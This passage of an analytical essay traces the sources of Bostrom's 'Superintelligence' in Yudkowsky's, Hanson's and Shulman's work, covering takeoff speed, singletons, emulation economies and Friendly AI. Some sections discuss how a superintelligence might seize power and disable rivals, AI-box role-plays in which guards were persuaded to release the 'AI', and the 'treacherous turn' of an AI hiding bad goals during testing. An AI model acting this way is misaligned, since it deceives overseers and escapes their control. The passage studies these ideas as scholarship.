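Several of the ideas in this model come from Yudkowsky. By 2008 he was using "optimization power" to measure how small a target a process can hit among all possible outcomes, whereas Bostrom uses the term for effort. The overhangs of hardware, content and algorithms in chapter 4 are versions of the "resource overhang" from the debate. The phrase "strong recursive self-improvement" in Bostrom's account of the crossover (pp. 75–76) resembles the title of Yudkowsky's post "Sustained Strong Recursion", from 5 December 2008. Bostrom cites that post in a note on the case where recalcitrance is constant and the AI does all the work (p. 274).

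Yudkowsky opened "Staring into the Singularity" in 1996 with an even earlier example of accelerating doublings. He supposed that computing speed doubles after every two years of research, and that AIs running on those computers take over the research. The first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on towards infinity. Bostrom's version differs in its details but grows in the same way, and both start from the historical pace of improvement in computers.

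Chapter 4 takes less from *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, which Yudkowsky published in 2013. Bostrom cites it there only as a more recent discussion of the gap between a village idiot and Einstein (p. 273). But the two works have similar frameworks. Yudkowsky mainly asks how much ability a mind gains by using its ability to improve itself, which he calls the return on cognitive reinvestment. High recalcitrance means a low return. "Recalcitrance" and "crossover" seem to be Bostrom's own terms, and his equation separates effort from difficulty more clearly than the 2008 posts do.

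### From a lead to a singleton

In chapter 5 Bostrom asks whether the leading project would get far enough ahead to dominate the world. To show the usual lead in important technologies, he lists six twentieth-century weapons and space technologies, including the atomic bomb and the launch of a satellite, in which the second superpower followed the first after 49, 36, 4, 1, 4 and 60 months (p. 80). So if a takeoff lasted only days, the leader would almost certainly finish before anyone else had started. If it lasted decades, several projects would very probably go through it together. For a takeoff of months or years, Bostrom thinks "it could easily go either way" (p. 82).

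Two projects can go through a takeoff at the same time and still end up far apart in capability. Bostrom gives the example of a takeoff that lasts a year, with nine months before the crossover and three after it (pp. 82–83). A project with a six-month lead would become superintelligent at month 12. Its rival, starting at month 6, would not reach the crossover until month 15. The leader would have those three months to disable its rival.

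He also says that rivals can usually catch up by copying the leader (p. 79), but he compares a follower who falls too far behind to a racing cyclist who has lost the shelter of the riders ahead. If the leader has moved to a more advanced system, its latest discoveries may be useless to anyone still using the old one. An AI would also have no disgruntled employees to sell its secrets, although Bostrom admits in a note that a thief could carry away the AI itself on a portable memory device (p. 275).

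A project with a decisive strategic advantage might choose not to use it. The United States was the only country with nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1949 and did not use them to conquer the world, although Bertrand Russell and John von Neumann both argued for threatening or launching a first strike (pp. 87–88). In 1946 the American government proposed giving control of nuclear technology to an international agency, and Stalin refused.

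Bostrom thinks a superintelligent AI would have fewer reasons than human groups to hold back from seizing power (pp. 88–89). States rarely risk everything they have for a small chance of a huge gain, but an AI might have goals that make such a gamble worthwhile. Human conspirators also have to fear each other. If 60 people in a group of 100 seize power, 35 of the 60 can then exclude the other 25, and 20 of those 35 can exclude the other 15. A single AI doesn't have this problem. With a large enough technological lead, it might also be able to take over without suffering heavy losses in a war.

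Under Bostrom's definition, the resulting singleton could be a tyrant or a machine, but also a world democracy or a strong, self-enforcing set of global norms (p. 83).

### How likely is a singleton?

Bostrom gives no probability that a singleton will form. His most direct statement comes late in the book, where he considers how cooperation before a takeoff would affect cooperation afterwards (pp. 251–252). He distinguishes an intelligence explosion that doesn't favour a single winner, presumably because it is fairly slow, from one that does. In the second case, he considers a singleton "likely" if the projects have not collaborated extensively beforehand. He doesn't say how likely the explosion is to favour a single winner, or how likely the projects are not to have collaborated extensively.

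Bostrom's other judgements are compatible with roughly even odds that a takeoff leads directly to a singleton. Suppose that a fast takeoff has a probability of 30 per cent, a moderate one 45 per cent and a slow one 25 per cent, and that they lead directly to a singleton 95, 50 and 5 per cent of the time. The overall chance is then 52 per cent. If the probabilities of the three speeds are instead 10, 60 and 30 per cent, it is 41 per cent. These numbers are invented, but both sets fit what he says about takeoffs.

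Yudkowsky sounded more confident in 2008 than Bostrom does. He called a fast local takeoff likely, and his "keyhole" argument implied that a gradual one was improbable, whereas Bostrom gives considerable attention to takeoffs lasting months or years. Yudkowsky's published chapter was a little more guarded. He said he assumed that large jumps in intelligence were possible partly out of caution and partly to discourage people from building AI they didn't understand, but also because he thought such jumps probable. By 2013 he was presenting the return on cognitive reinvestment as an open research problem.

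Hanson described the institute's view more bluntly. In *Shulman On Superorgs* he wrote that the institute was built around the idea that "a single powerful mind" would soon rule the world. This opponent's summary doesn't fit everyone on the staff equally well, since Shulman had written about arms control between rival states, but it would be an unfair summary of *Superintelligence*. Bostrom also thought a single winner was a serious danger, but he was less sure that there would be one.

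### How many powers could become one

Bostrom devotes chapter 11 to worlds in which no single project becomes dominant. Most of the chapter concerns work and welfare, but at the end he argues that many powers might later merge into one (pp. 176–184).

This could happen through a second breakthrough (pp. 177–178). For example, if brain emulation came first, the emulations might invent a self-improving AI. A very short lead could then be enough. If research went a thousand times faster than it does now, a project three days ahead would have the equivalent of an eight-year lead. This advantage would disappear if secrets also spread a thousand times faster.

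Some powers might also grow because their members were unusually loyal. Bostrom (p. 178) credits this argument to Shulman. The Singularity Institute had published Shulman's paper on it, *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms* (2010), which defines a superorganism as a group of related emulations whose members are ready to sacrifice themselves for its shared aims.

Shulman first argues that superorganisms could be more productive than other emulations. People do their best work when they are rested and interested, which is only a small part of the time. The owner of an emulation could save a copy of it at its peak, run that copy for an hour, delete it and start again with a fresh one. Shulman thinks this might multiply output on short tasks several times over. A superorganism could also teach thousands or millions of copies in different ways, keep the most successful and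 delete the rest. Emulations that valued their own survival would resist these practices, but members of a superorganism would agree to them. In a competitive market, even a modest advantage would let superorganisms outbid other emulations for the computers they all need to survive.

The same method would produce reliable soldiers and officials. A government could test an emulation thoroughly, save it while it was loyal and run billions of copies, replacing each one before its views had time to change. Shulman points out that a police force made up of such copies could protect a liberal constitution or enforce a permanent tyranny. Bostrom quotes this passage at length (p. 180).

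Shulman argues that emulations could accept deletion calmly. Soldiers already risk death for their countries, he says, and would presumably do so more readily if copies of them could carry on with their lives. He also cites a survey in which more than a third of philosophers accepted or leaned towards the view that a person survives when a machine destroys the body and builds an exact copy elsewhere. It is harder to argue that a deleted emulation survives in another copy, because the two are more like siblings than like one person at two times. Bostrom notes that copying a selfish man called Bob would produce two people with different aims, since each would care about himself (p. 289). Shulman answers that even a selfish emulation would want its future copies to care about each other, and could train them to.

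Bostrom extends the argument to any group whose members all share a goal, whether or not they are copies of one person (p. 179). Large organisations are inefficient partly because their members pursue their own interests, and anyone who could design the motives of digital minds could remove much of this inefficiency. Firms and states could then grow much larger. Bostrom also says that relying on copies has a disadvantage, because a group descended from one person would have a narrower range of talents.

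The remaining route is a treaty (pp. 180–184). Superintelligent powers would gain a great deal from avoiding wars and arms races, but each would worry about cheating. Bostrom suggests using lie detectors on officials, but notes that a leader could order a secret weapons programme and then have the memory of the order erased. If the powers could design a trustworthy agency to enforce their treaty, it would have to be strong enough to overrule any of them, and so would be a singleton. They might also fail to agree on how to divide the gains. For instance, one power could commit itself irrevocably, before the others did, to rejecting any deal that gave it less than 99 per cent. Bostrom nevertheless sees no clear reason why this should delay an agreement for long, if there is ever going to be one. He thinks a singleton might emerge by treaty almost as soon as the transition is over (p. 184).

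Shulman had also anticipated parts of the other two routes. He proposed that rival states could enforce a treaty through joint teams of inspectors, made up of copies from each side. The states would regularly reset the inspectors to an earlier saved version so that they could not take military secrets home. He thought such arrangements, on a larger scale, could unite many superorganisms into a global singleton. He also imagined a war in which an attacker destroys its enemy but loses 90 per cent of its own people. Ordinary individuals would find this terrible, but a superorganism could replace its dead with copies. When discussing a second breakthrough, Bostrom says losing nine-tenths of its population would scarcely deter an attacker that kept backups (pp. 177–178). He doesn't cite Shulman for this, though he cites him on superorganisms a few lines later.

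The borrowing went in both directions. Shulman took the concept of a singleton from Bostrom's 2006 article and the economics of emulations from Hanson. He presented his argument on 27 January 2010 at the Oxford Martin School, where Bostrom held a post, in a seminar titled *Evolutionary pressures on the values of brain emulations or artificial intelligence*. This was a year before the first draft of Bostrom's book circulated.

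Chapter 11 therefore differs less from the institute's view than its subject suggests. Bostrom starts with Hanson's world of many competing powers and ends by explaining how it might come under one ruler, relying partly on a Singularity Institute paper. Hanson described Shulman's argument as an "auxiliary argument" for the institute's view. He was slow to discuss it in public, and *[link] Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, a LessWrong post, criticized him for continuing to write about the economics of emulation without mentioning a paper that contained many of the same ideas. Bostrom added the more general account of loyalty and the analysis of bargaining.

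### Hanson's objection to the book

Hanson reviewed *Superintelligence* on his blog in July 2014 and found the same problem in it as in Yudkowsky's views. He accepted that machines would probably surpass people at nearly every mental task, but he could not see how one project with a tiny fraction of the world's resources could go, within weeks, from being weaker than a single person to being able to take over the world.

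According to Hanson, "intelligence" is only a name for being good at many mental tasks, and it depends on a large number of separate skills, or modules. Brundage quotes him as saying that "there's no one place to improve it". Hanson argued that to innovate much better than the rest of the world, a project would need better versions of thousands of modules, more than a team the size of a rocket or bomb programme could produce. Better software does help people write better software, but it helps people outside the project too. He compared the idea to someone in the year 1000 hearing that industry is coming and imagining a blacksmith forging an industry alone. In November he added that Bostrom had given no argument for expecting a local explosion and had just assumed that readers would think it likely enough to matter.

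The accusation is too strong, because Bostrom argues about speed in chapter 4 and about leads in chapter 5. Hanson also misquoted the passage in which Bostrom calls a singleton likely. Bostrom introduces his condition with "The second case is that" and then says that the explosion encourages a single winner. Hanson left those words out and so presented one of two possibilities as a prediction.

The best reply to Hanson's main point draws on Bostrom's discussion of the size and secrecy of projects. The winner need not start small. The Manhattan Project brought a very large share of the world's best physicists to Los Alamos, and even when the outside world has more talent, most of it isn't working on the system in question (p. 75). A project therefore has to outpace other AI projects rather than the combined efforts of humanity. If progress speeds up sharply after the crossover, an ordinary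 lead of a few months could be enough, especially if rivals can't use the leader's latest discoveries. Hanson allowed that emulation might bring sudden gains.

This reply shows that a local explosion is possible, but not that it is likely. It depends on rivals not having similar systems approaching the crossover at the same time. If they do, they get the same feedback, as Hanson said. And if a winner needs the resources of a large state, the "nine hackers in a basement" Bostrom mentions (p. 64) become much less plausible, and Hanson is right about the small project he had in mind.

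In December 2026, the race looks more like Hanson's picture than Yudkowsky's. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google all have models near the front, and the best open-weight models, which anyone can download, come from China and are only months behind, so ideas evidently spread quickly between developers. But these systems acquired a wide range of abilities from general training methods, so Hanson seems to have been wrong to expect that people would have to improve thousands of modules separately. The close race also does not rule out a singleton. A lead of a few months is typical of Bostrom's historical examples, and in his year-long takeoff a six-month lead was enough. AI already writes most of the leading developers' code and does a growing share of their research, but people still direct much of the work. The important test of Bostrom's argument is whether the gaps between developers widen once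 AI systems do most of the work, which they do not yet do.

Hanson knew both authors' work well and had no wish to agree with either, so his finding the same flaw in both is significant. His criticism supports Goertzel's claim about the core of the book, because the case for danger in chapter 8 relies on the premise Hanson attacked. Without that premise, a superintelligence with bad goals might face rivals strong enough to stop it. Bostrom's suggestion that a singleton could form later is a partial defence, since a world of many powers might not last. But the shared premise does not prove that Bostrom took it from Yudkowsky. Good had argued in 1965 that machines would design better machines, and Bostrom had published on singletons before the 2008 debate. The notes to chapter 4 are better evidence of borrowing.

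Hanson's complaint also counts against the idea that Bostrom just wrote up Yudkowsky's case in a more respectable form. Yudkowsky had defended the local explosion against Hanson for weeks, with arguments about brains, evolution and the difficulty of sharing discoveries between different designs. Bostrom had read the debate, but he answers Hanson's objection only indirectly, in a few pages on copying and secrecy. The 2008 posts contain fuller arguments for and against the premise than *Superintelligence* does.

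## An economy of copied minds

Hanson doubted that one project would outgrow the rest of the world, and he had worked out an alternative in detail. Bostrom adopts much of it in chapter 11, where he describes an economy with many competing owners, little regulation, strong property rights and digital minds that become cheap fairly quickly (pp. 160–176). He names Hanson as the economist most closely associated with this kind of model (p. 160). In a note, he explains that he chose this scenario because standard economics makes it easiest to analyse, and that it isn't necessarily the most likely or the best (p. 286).

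### Hanson's contract lawyer

In his 1994 essay "If Uploads Come First", Hanson assumed that people would learn to emulate brains before they understood them well enough to write AI or redesign a mind. These emulations, which he called "uploads", would therefore have ordinary human personalities, but anyone with the hardware could copy them.

He imagined an upload who works as a contract lawyer and doesn't care whether more people like her exist. Someone offers to pay for a copy. She agrees if she expects the copy to earn enough to find life worth living, even if it starts out in debt for its computer and body. If just a few lawyers reason like this, they keep making copies until the pay for contract law falls to the lowest wage that any of them will accept. More lawyers are then working than before, but a large share of them are copies of one woman, and many other lawyers have lost their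 jobs.

Copying would also change what workers value. Uploads who accept low pay and value life even when it is hard would multiply fastest, and lenders would seek them out because they are the most likely to repay. Hanson expected uploads to come to see the deletion of a copy as little worse than forgetting a party after drinking too much. Bostrom makes the same comparison in a note, without citing Hanson for it (p. 288).

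Hanson still thought nearly everyone could gain, because total wealth would rise. People who owned shares in firms that lent to uploads could stop working and keep getting richer. If governments wanted to help the losers, they should tax uploads rather than ban them. Delaying uploads would make matters worse, since computers would be cheaper by then and the first few uploads could fill almost every job at once. He also wanted uploads to live and trade alongside everyone else, because segregated groups are more likely to revolt. He thought treating uploads as property might be "especially unwise".

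### Growth modes and growth models

Hanson later studied how fast such an economy would grow. His 1998 paper "Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence" uses a simple model in which machines gradually take over human jobs. At first, they make the remaining workers more productive, and wages rise. Once machines can do most jobs, wages can fall as fast as computer prices, while the economy grows ten or more times as fast as before. The model covers any kind of machine intelligence, not only brain emulation.

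Hanson's other approach was historical, and it produced the doubling times that Bostrom quotes in chapter 1: 224,000 years for foraging, 909 for farming and 6.3 for industry. Hanson calls these periods growth modes. The change to farming made growth about 246 times as fast, and the change to industry made it another 144 times as fast. A further change of either size would cut the doubling time to between 9 and 16 days, which is where the figure of about two weeks comes from. At that rate the economy would grow about 70-million-fold in a year.

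Two past changes are very little evidence for predicting another, and the pattern doesn't show what would cause it. Bostrom therefore writes that the case for taking a machine intelligence revolution seriously "need not rely on curve-fitting exercises". Chapter 11 doesn't depend on a two-week doubling time either. The argument about wages assumes only that machines can do the work and are cheap to copy.

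### Wages and capital

Suppose a human clerk earns $30 an hour and needs $5 an hour to live, while an equally good digital clerk costs $2 an hour to run. As long as clerks earn more than $2, anyone can profit by making another copy. The extra copies push the wage down to $2, which is less than a human needs to live. If computing then becomes half as expensive, the wage falls to $1. People would keep only the jobs in which customers prefer a human, as they might with athletes, artists or lovers (p. 160).

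The lost wages would go to whoever owns the machines. Bostrom puts capital's usual share of world income at about 30 per cent, with workers receiving the rest (p. 161). If machines count as capital and do all the work, capital's share approaches 100 per cent. The table shows the effect on two households if world income also grows twentyfold.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| World income | 100 | 2,000 |
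| Income of human workers | 70 | close to 0 |
| Income of capital owners | 30 | close to 2,000 |
| Household with $40,000 in wages and $2,000 from investments | $42,000 | about $133,000 |
| Household with $40,000 in wages and no investments | $40,000 | close to $0 |

*Apart from the 30 per cent share, all figures here and in the clerk example are invented.*

The first household does well only if its investments rise with the whole economy, so that it keeps its share of the world's capital. Many people have no such share, and in Denmark and Sweden 30 per cent of the population report debts larger than their assets (p. 162). Pension schemes that depend on current workers' contributions would also run short of money.

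Supporting everyone would nevertheless become affordable. Bostrom calculates that paying 7 billion people $90,000 a year would cost $630 trillion, ten times the world's annual output when he wrote. After two more centuries of growth at the twentieth century's rate, these payments would cost about 3 per cent of world output, and an intelligence explosion might bring that much growth far sooner (p. 287).

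According to *Superintelligence 17*, the reading group's post on these pages, the economist Tyler Cowen expected smart machines always to complement human workers rather than replace them. People who were good at working with machines would grow rich and hire the others as something like personal servants. A doctor, for example, might become a motivational coach. Katja Grace found it hard to imagine a person earning more than a machine costs to run once the machine could do everything the person can. Cowen's prediction therefore depends on rich customers continuing to want human company, which Bostrom also considers possible but uncertain.

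### What happened to the horses

Technology has on the whole raised human wages for two centuries, and Bostrom uses horses to show that such a trend can reverse. Carriages and ploughs made horses more productive, but cars and tractors then replaced horses, whose number in the United States fell from about 26 million in 1915 to 2 million by the early 1950s. The number later recovered to just under 10 million, mainly because Americans had grown richer and could afford to ride for pleasure (pp. 161–163).

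Bostrom points out that the comparison fails in several ways. Unlike horses, people own capital and could live on the income from it, and they can vote for taxes and pensions. The number of horses fell along with demand for their work because owners decide how many to breed. Low wages alone would not make the human population fall in the same way, since people decide for themselves how many children to have. But the recovery in horse numbers is less reassuring than it seems, because nobody has built a complete substitute for a horse. If a cheap machine looked, smelled and behaved exactly like one, fewer people would keep real horses.

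### The return of Malthus

The two-household example assumes a fixed population. Thomas Malthus, an English economist writing around 1800, argued that if wages rise, workers raise more children, and the extra workers bring wages back down. Bostrom thinks this roughly describes most of history (p. 163). Incomes have risen since the Industrial Revolution because output has grown faster than population. That depends partly on people reproducing slowly, whereas software can copy itself in minutes.

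If digital minds started with incomes a hundred times their running costs, their number doubled every day, and the economy doubled every two weeks, their average income would fall to the running cost in just over seven days. With no economic growth at all, this would happen only half a day sooner. Settling space would not help for long, because unchecked copying is exponential, while the volume that settlers could claim would grow only with the cube of time, even if they travelled at the speed of light.

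Property rights could let a clan stay rich if it limits its numbers and keeps its capital, while clans that copy freely become poor (p. 165). But if the state shares the wealth among all minds, including each new copy, everyone eventually falls to subsistence. Hanson saw individuals facing the same choice. *Racing Toward The Spike* quotes his view that the typical copy would earn close to subsistence, but that someone who limited copying could turn "an initial nest egg into fabulous wealth".

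Voting would be a problem too. One member of the reading group pointed out that most people want everyone to be able to vote, almost everyone to be able to reproduce, and nobody to be able to buy elections, and that these wishes conflict once anyone can pay to create new voters. In the comments on *Superintelligence 18*, another member suggested giving each family of copies a fixed number of votes and a basic income, and making the family support its own members. Someone replied that families who spent their money on comfort would still have to defend their money against families who spent everything on competing. Only an authority strong enough to enforce the law everywhere could protect them, and such an authority would amount to a singleton.

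Bostrom imagines that most humans in such a world might be poor and idle, living on meagre savings or state subsidies (p. 166). They would be idle because work could cost more than it paid, as in his example where an hour's labour earns one cent but requires two cents' worth of extra food (pp. 287–288). Grace thought this poverty unlikely, because people would first have to lose much of their property or have very many children.

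A note that draws on Shulman gives a better reason to worry about property (p. 287). If digital society runs a thousand times as fast as human society, someone who hopes to live another 50 years needs the digital society's government to respect human property for what that society experiences as 50,000 years. Even if the risk of a ruinous war or similar disaster were only 0.01 per cent in each of those years, the chance of avoiding one for all 50,000 would be about 0.7 per cent.

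### Willing servants with short lives

Up to this point Bostrom mostly follows Hanson, though he pays more attention to what might go wrong for humans. He then argues that if the machine workers are conscious, their welfare could matter more than anything else about the outcome, because they might greatly outnumber people (p. 167).

Bostrom doubts that it would make much difference whether the copied workers were slaves or free. A free worker on a subsistence wage has nothing left after paying for necessities, and a slave's owner pays for the same necessities. If the law required higher wages, investors could copy workers who were happy to hand the surplus back, whom Bostrom calls "voluntary slaves".

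A participant whom another member addressed as Robin, presumably Hanson, rejected this in the reading group. He wrote that having a low wage "is just not like being a slave". Most people in history were poor but did not live like slaves, and emulations could be poor without hunger, cold or illness. He also saw no reason to select workers for generosity to their employers, since workers close to subsistence would have little to give. He was right that freedom involves more than spare income, because a free worker can refuse a job. But this freedom would be worth less to workers whom investors had chosen because they would never want to refuse.

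Bostrom suggests that many digital workers might live for only one day of their own time (p. 168). His reasons are mostly those in Shulman's 2010 paper on superorganisms, such as replacing tired copies with rested ones and resetting workers before they can turn disloyal. This would suit a trained shop assistant, who may need to remember new information for only twenty minutes, better than someone writing a book, who has to remember the previous days' work.

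Bostrom goes further than Shulman or Hanson by asking whether the workers would enjoy their lives. He thinks we can infer little about emulations from surveys of human happiness, in which people rate themselves at an average of 3.1 on a scale from 1 to 4, because owners could adjust their workers' moods with the digital equivalent of drugs or surgery, and would choose whichever mood was most productive (p. 170). The emulation economy could be close to paradise if that mood were "joyful eagerness", but it might contain more misery than any economy before it if the mood were an anxious fixation on avoiding mistakes. Bostrom does not claim to know which is more likely.

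### A rich society with nobody in it

Bostrom's bleakest scenario begins where Hanson ended his 1994 forecast, at the point when people learn to alter minds substantially, perhaps by merging copies or splitting off parts of them. Hanson thought it was too hard to predict what would happen after that.

Suppose engineers can separate an emulation's mental abilities into modules and connect them to modules from other minds. An emulation that needs arithmetic can then hire a specialist module. It might go on to hire modules for language, and eventually for decisions about its own life. Emulations that preferred to think for themselves would lose out over time to more efficient competitors. In the end, networks of modules might replace complete minds altogether. If these networks were not conscious, society could be richer and cleverer than today's but have nobody to benefit from it, which Bostrom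 calls "a Disneyland without children" (p. 173).

Every step is uncertain. Bostrom acknowledges that modules might work well only in sets that resemble a human mind, and that nobody knows which kinds of information processing produce consciousness. He argues only that people have no good reason to be confident that competition would preserve consciousness.

Most of this material is ten years older than the book. *The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom 2004) called the scenario "The Mindless Outsourcers". The book renames the paper's arithmetic supplier from Arithmetic-Modules Inc. to Gauss-Modules, Inc., but keeps the knitted cardigans. The paper's other scenario, "All-Work-And-No-Fun", also reappears almost word for word. In it, workers are still conscious, but competition has replaced love, art, play and humour with endless dull work (p. 175).

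Evolution has not so far eliminated the enjoyment of music and jokes. Bostrom suggests that they may have survived because they advertise qualities that are hard to see directly, as a peacock's tail advertises health. Future minds could prove their qualities more easily by letting an auditor inspect their code. A member of the reading group objected that people could already do something similar, yet men don't court women with a certificate of wealth from an accountancy firm. Others replied that the first man to try it would look strange, and that good taste shows social skill as well as wealth. These replies give some reason to think that display could persist even when easier proof is available, at least among human-like minds.

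The 2004 paper also proposed a remedy, which the book's pages on these scenarios leave out. A government could tax outsourcing and subsidise minds capable of a worthwhile life. But a country that did this alone would fall behind its rivals, so Bostrom concluded that only a singleton could control evolution in the long run. Chapter 8 of *Superintelligence* treats a different danger as the main one, a singleton with the wrong goals. Chapter 11 merely notes that it would be valuable for somebody to be able to intervene if things went badly (p. 171).

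Bostrom circulated a draft of the paper in May 2001. He announced the finished version to Yudkowsky's circle in 2004 on SL4, a mailing list that Yudkowsky had founded, and wrote that it had been lying around half-written since 2001. The paper owes its economics to Hanson. It cites his 1994 essay for the economics of uploading and thanks him for comments.

### Hanson's kinder judgement

*Growing Children For Bostrom's Disneyland* (2014), a post on the blog *Slate Star Codex*, contrasts page 173 of Bostrom's book with Hanson's milder view of the same future. Hanson set out that view at length in *The Age of Em* (Oxford University Press, 2016), where "em" is short for "emulation". He expected the em economy to double every month or so, and thought the era might last only a year or two of calendar time, though fast ems would experience it as far longer.

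The book assumes that ems arrive before other kinds of human-level AI. In a talk about it, Hanson explained that experienced AI researchers typically told him their field had come 5 to 10 per cent of the way to human abilities in twenty years. At that pace, the rest would take two to four centuries. AI has since advanced so quickly that this estimate looks badly wrong, which makes a world run by ems much less likely. Bostrom's argument about wages is less affected, because he applies it to AI as well as to emulations.

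While Hanson was still working on the book, *Superintelligence 18* quoted his plea to readers who found such a future repellent. He compared them to parents thinking of disowning a child, and said such parents should study the child's life before deciding. He wrote that foragers used to despise the way farmers lived, and farmers despised industrial life. He asked his readers to see the new era as its typical residents would, and to find out what those residents enjoyed and took pride in. If readers still wanted to disown their descendants after that, he could not confidently tell them they were wrong.

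Hanson thus gives great weight to what the minds want. He had written in 1994 that uploads who copied themselves would evidently prefer many poor copies to one rich one, much as parents today accept the expense of children. Bostrom's scenario makes such preferences weaker evidence of a good life, because investors could select workers who were content with almost anything. Hanson could answer that natural selection also shaped people's attachment to life, and that few people consider their own lives worthless for that reason. This answer works only for minds that have experiences. The Disneyland scenario has no such minds, so Hanson's plea to take their point of view doesn't apply to it.

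### What the institute had published

The Singularity Institute's staff had written about parts of this world. Salamon and her co-authors discussed the economics of software minds in 2010, and Shulman's paper that year started from Hanson's economics. But Shulman was mainly interested in which emulations would win and how they might bring about a singleton. In 2013 Yudkowsky wrote about automation and jobs, largely to argue that AI was not causing unemployment at the time.

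Yudkowsky came closest to the Disneyland scenario in "Value is Fragile", a blog post from January 2009. He imagined a machine with every human value except concern for conscious experience, which would go on making discoveries that nobody was there to enjoy. He blamed the machine's incomplete values, whereas Bostrom blames competition, which could have the same result even if nobody designed such a machine. Bostrom's paper predates the post by more than four years.

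Two years before Bostrom's book came out, Sotala (2012), an author associated with the institute, drew on Bostrom's ideas in *Technology will destroy human nature*. The paper listed the inability to become "mindless outsourcers", an idea it credited to Bostrom, among the limits that have so far kept human nature intact.

The repackaging claim is therefore wrong about most of these pages. The economics comes from Hanson, and the unconscious society comes from Bostrom's own earlier work. The institute's clearest contributions are Shulman's work on short-lived copies and on the risk to human property.

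### Whether the chapter belongs in the book

Peter McCluskey, who reviewed *Superintelligence* on his blog in July 2014, thought that Hanson had probably inspired the material on emulations, but that Bostrom was more interested in weighing risks than in predicting the most likely outcome. McCluskey didn't consider the emulation scenario a real alternative to the rest of the book, because he thought AI with a cleaner design would eventually replace the emulations. He also doubted that competition would have time to remove many of their human traits before then.

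In the comments below the review, a reader called Paul argued that dozens of small improvements, each found by trial and error, could take emulations far from human nature. McCluskey answered that the few drugs known to raise productivity, such as caffeine, hardly change a person's humanity. Bostrom agrees with McCluskey that the era of human-like emulations would be brief (p. 169). But the objection weakens the Disneyland scenario less, because Bostrom thinks an unconscious society is most likely to come from AI, which could produce one without emulations (p. 172).

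The Doof Media reviewer had suggested that Bostrom included Hanson's ideas for the sake of Hanson's academic standing. In a 2015 forum discussion with the reviewer, a reader thought that Bostrom simply found the scenario plausible. The reviewer largely agreed, and added that Bostrom was trying to be complete and would have slighted Hanson by leaving the scenario out, but still felt that its inclusion was "just a bit forced".

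The argument of chapter 8 does not depend on these pages. Bostrom includes them because a multipolar outcome might happen anyway, and some people might even aim for one, hoping that rival superintelligences would keep one another in check (p. 159). He argues in chapter 11 that competition could also destroy most of what people value, so even someone who accepts Hanson's objection to a local explosion would have reason to worry.

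This conclusion also goes beyond the problem that Yudkowsky hoped to solve with Friendly AI. When Bostrom describes the willing servants, he assumes that owners can already give their machines whatever motives they want (p. 168). Even if each owner fully controlled its own machines, competition among the owners could produce a world that none of them would have chosen.

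## From Friendly AI to a map of control methods

In chapter 11 Bostrom largely assumes that owners can control their machines. In chapters 9, 10 and 12 he examines whether they can, the subject the Singularity Institute had worked on longest. Yudkowsky's plan was to build a single self-improving AI with the right goals before anyone built one with the wrong goals. Bostrom starts from a list of possible ways to control an AI, several of which Yudkowsky had rejected in 2001.

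### Friendly AI as a design project

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) set out to design AI that would help people and not harm them, however intelligent it became. He therefore ruled out any solution that depended on limiting the AI's intelligence or giving it false beliefs. He thought such a solution might work well at first, but expected it to fail completely in the long run. He also told designers to assume that nobody could restrain the AI by force.

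He explained this kind of caution with the example of a toll bridge. Someone cautiously forecasting the bridge's income would assume half the expected traffic, but a cautious engineer would plan for ten times the expected traffic, most of it fifteen-ton trucks. Designers of a Friendly AI should likewise prepare for a takeoff lasting weeks or hours, an AI that can hide bad intentions, and no chance to recover from a serious mistake.

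He divided the work into content (getting a particular decision right), acquisition (being able to learn what is right) and structure (wanting to learn it). He thought people spent too much time arguing about content. Programmers were almost certain to make mistakes, so it was more important to build an AI that would want to find and correct them.

Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, ranked the tasks of Friendly AI by difficulty. Keeping a goal fixed while the AI rewrote itself was the easiest in theory, choosing a good goal was harder, and specifying a goal in a way that wouldn't wipe out humanity was the hardest. For example, an AI trained to make people smile might fill the solar system with tiny smiley faces. A project would have to complete all three tasks before anyone else built a self-improving AI without doing them.

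Yudkowsky (2006) began a draft of his chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* by warning that people decide too early that they understand AI. He distinguished philosophical failure, which is building the wrong thing, from technical failure, which is building something that doesn't work as its makers think. He illustrated technical failure with a possibly apocryphal story about a neural network that the US Army trained to spot camouflaged tanks, but that learned to tell cloudy days from sunny ones instead.

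The programme later became more mathematical. In October 2013, according to notes published by Open Philanthropy (2013), Yudkowsky's next job was to describe open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, while his colleagues organised workshops. Paul Christiano was extending work from a November 2012 workshop on how a system could reason about its own reasoning. That problem matters for keeping a system's goal fixed while it modifies itself, a task Yudkowsky had called relatively straightforward nine years earlier.

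### Confinement, and AI that only answers questions

In 2001 Yudkowsky thought that people who planned to restrain an AI were treating it like a resentful human prisoner. He thought the many safeguards they added would matter only after the AI had started to go wrong, when it would be too late. He wrote that if you began to think in terms of "controlling" the AI, you should "lose your Friendship programmer's license".

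He accepted some safeguards. Radiation can flip a bit in a computer's memory, and a Friendly AI would want protection against such errors as much as its programmers did. In 2004 he added that a young Friendly AI that couldn't work out what humanity wanted should call a programmer, suspend itself or shut down rather than guess. These safeguards depend on the AI's cooperation, whereas confinement is meant to work without it.

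A common suggestion was to isolate a dangerous AI and have a human guard refuse to release it. In 2002 Yudkowsky played such an AI in text conversations with two people who were confident they would refuse. Both let him out, and he did not publish the conversations. Two role-plays are weak evidence of how often this would happen, but a superintelligence would presumably be more persuasive than Yudkowsky.

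He also doubted that an AI could avoid the problem of goals by only answering questions. In a reply quoted in *Superintelligence 15*, a post for the online reading group, he argued that such an AI would still need goals to decide what information to gather, how to improve its own code and which of countless possible answers to give. He thought people overlook this because telling someone the time doesn't feel like pursuing a goal.

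### Two agency problems

Bostrom begins chapter 9 with two versions of the principal–agent problem, in which one party relies on another that may have different aims (pp. 127–129). One arises between a project's sponsor and its developers. A government that pays for an AI, for example, has to worry that its programmers might secretly build the AI to serve themselves. Organisations already deal with this kind of problem by vetting and supervising their staff.

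The other arises between the project and the AI. Ordinary management may not work here, because good behaviour during testing is poor evidence of good goals. An AI with bad goals has reason to behave well while it is weak and to stop pretending once it is strong enough, a change Bostrom calls the "treacherous turn" (pp. 116–119). A project therefore has to put its control methods in place before the AI becomes superintelligent.

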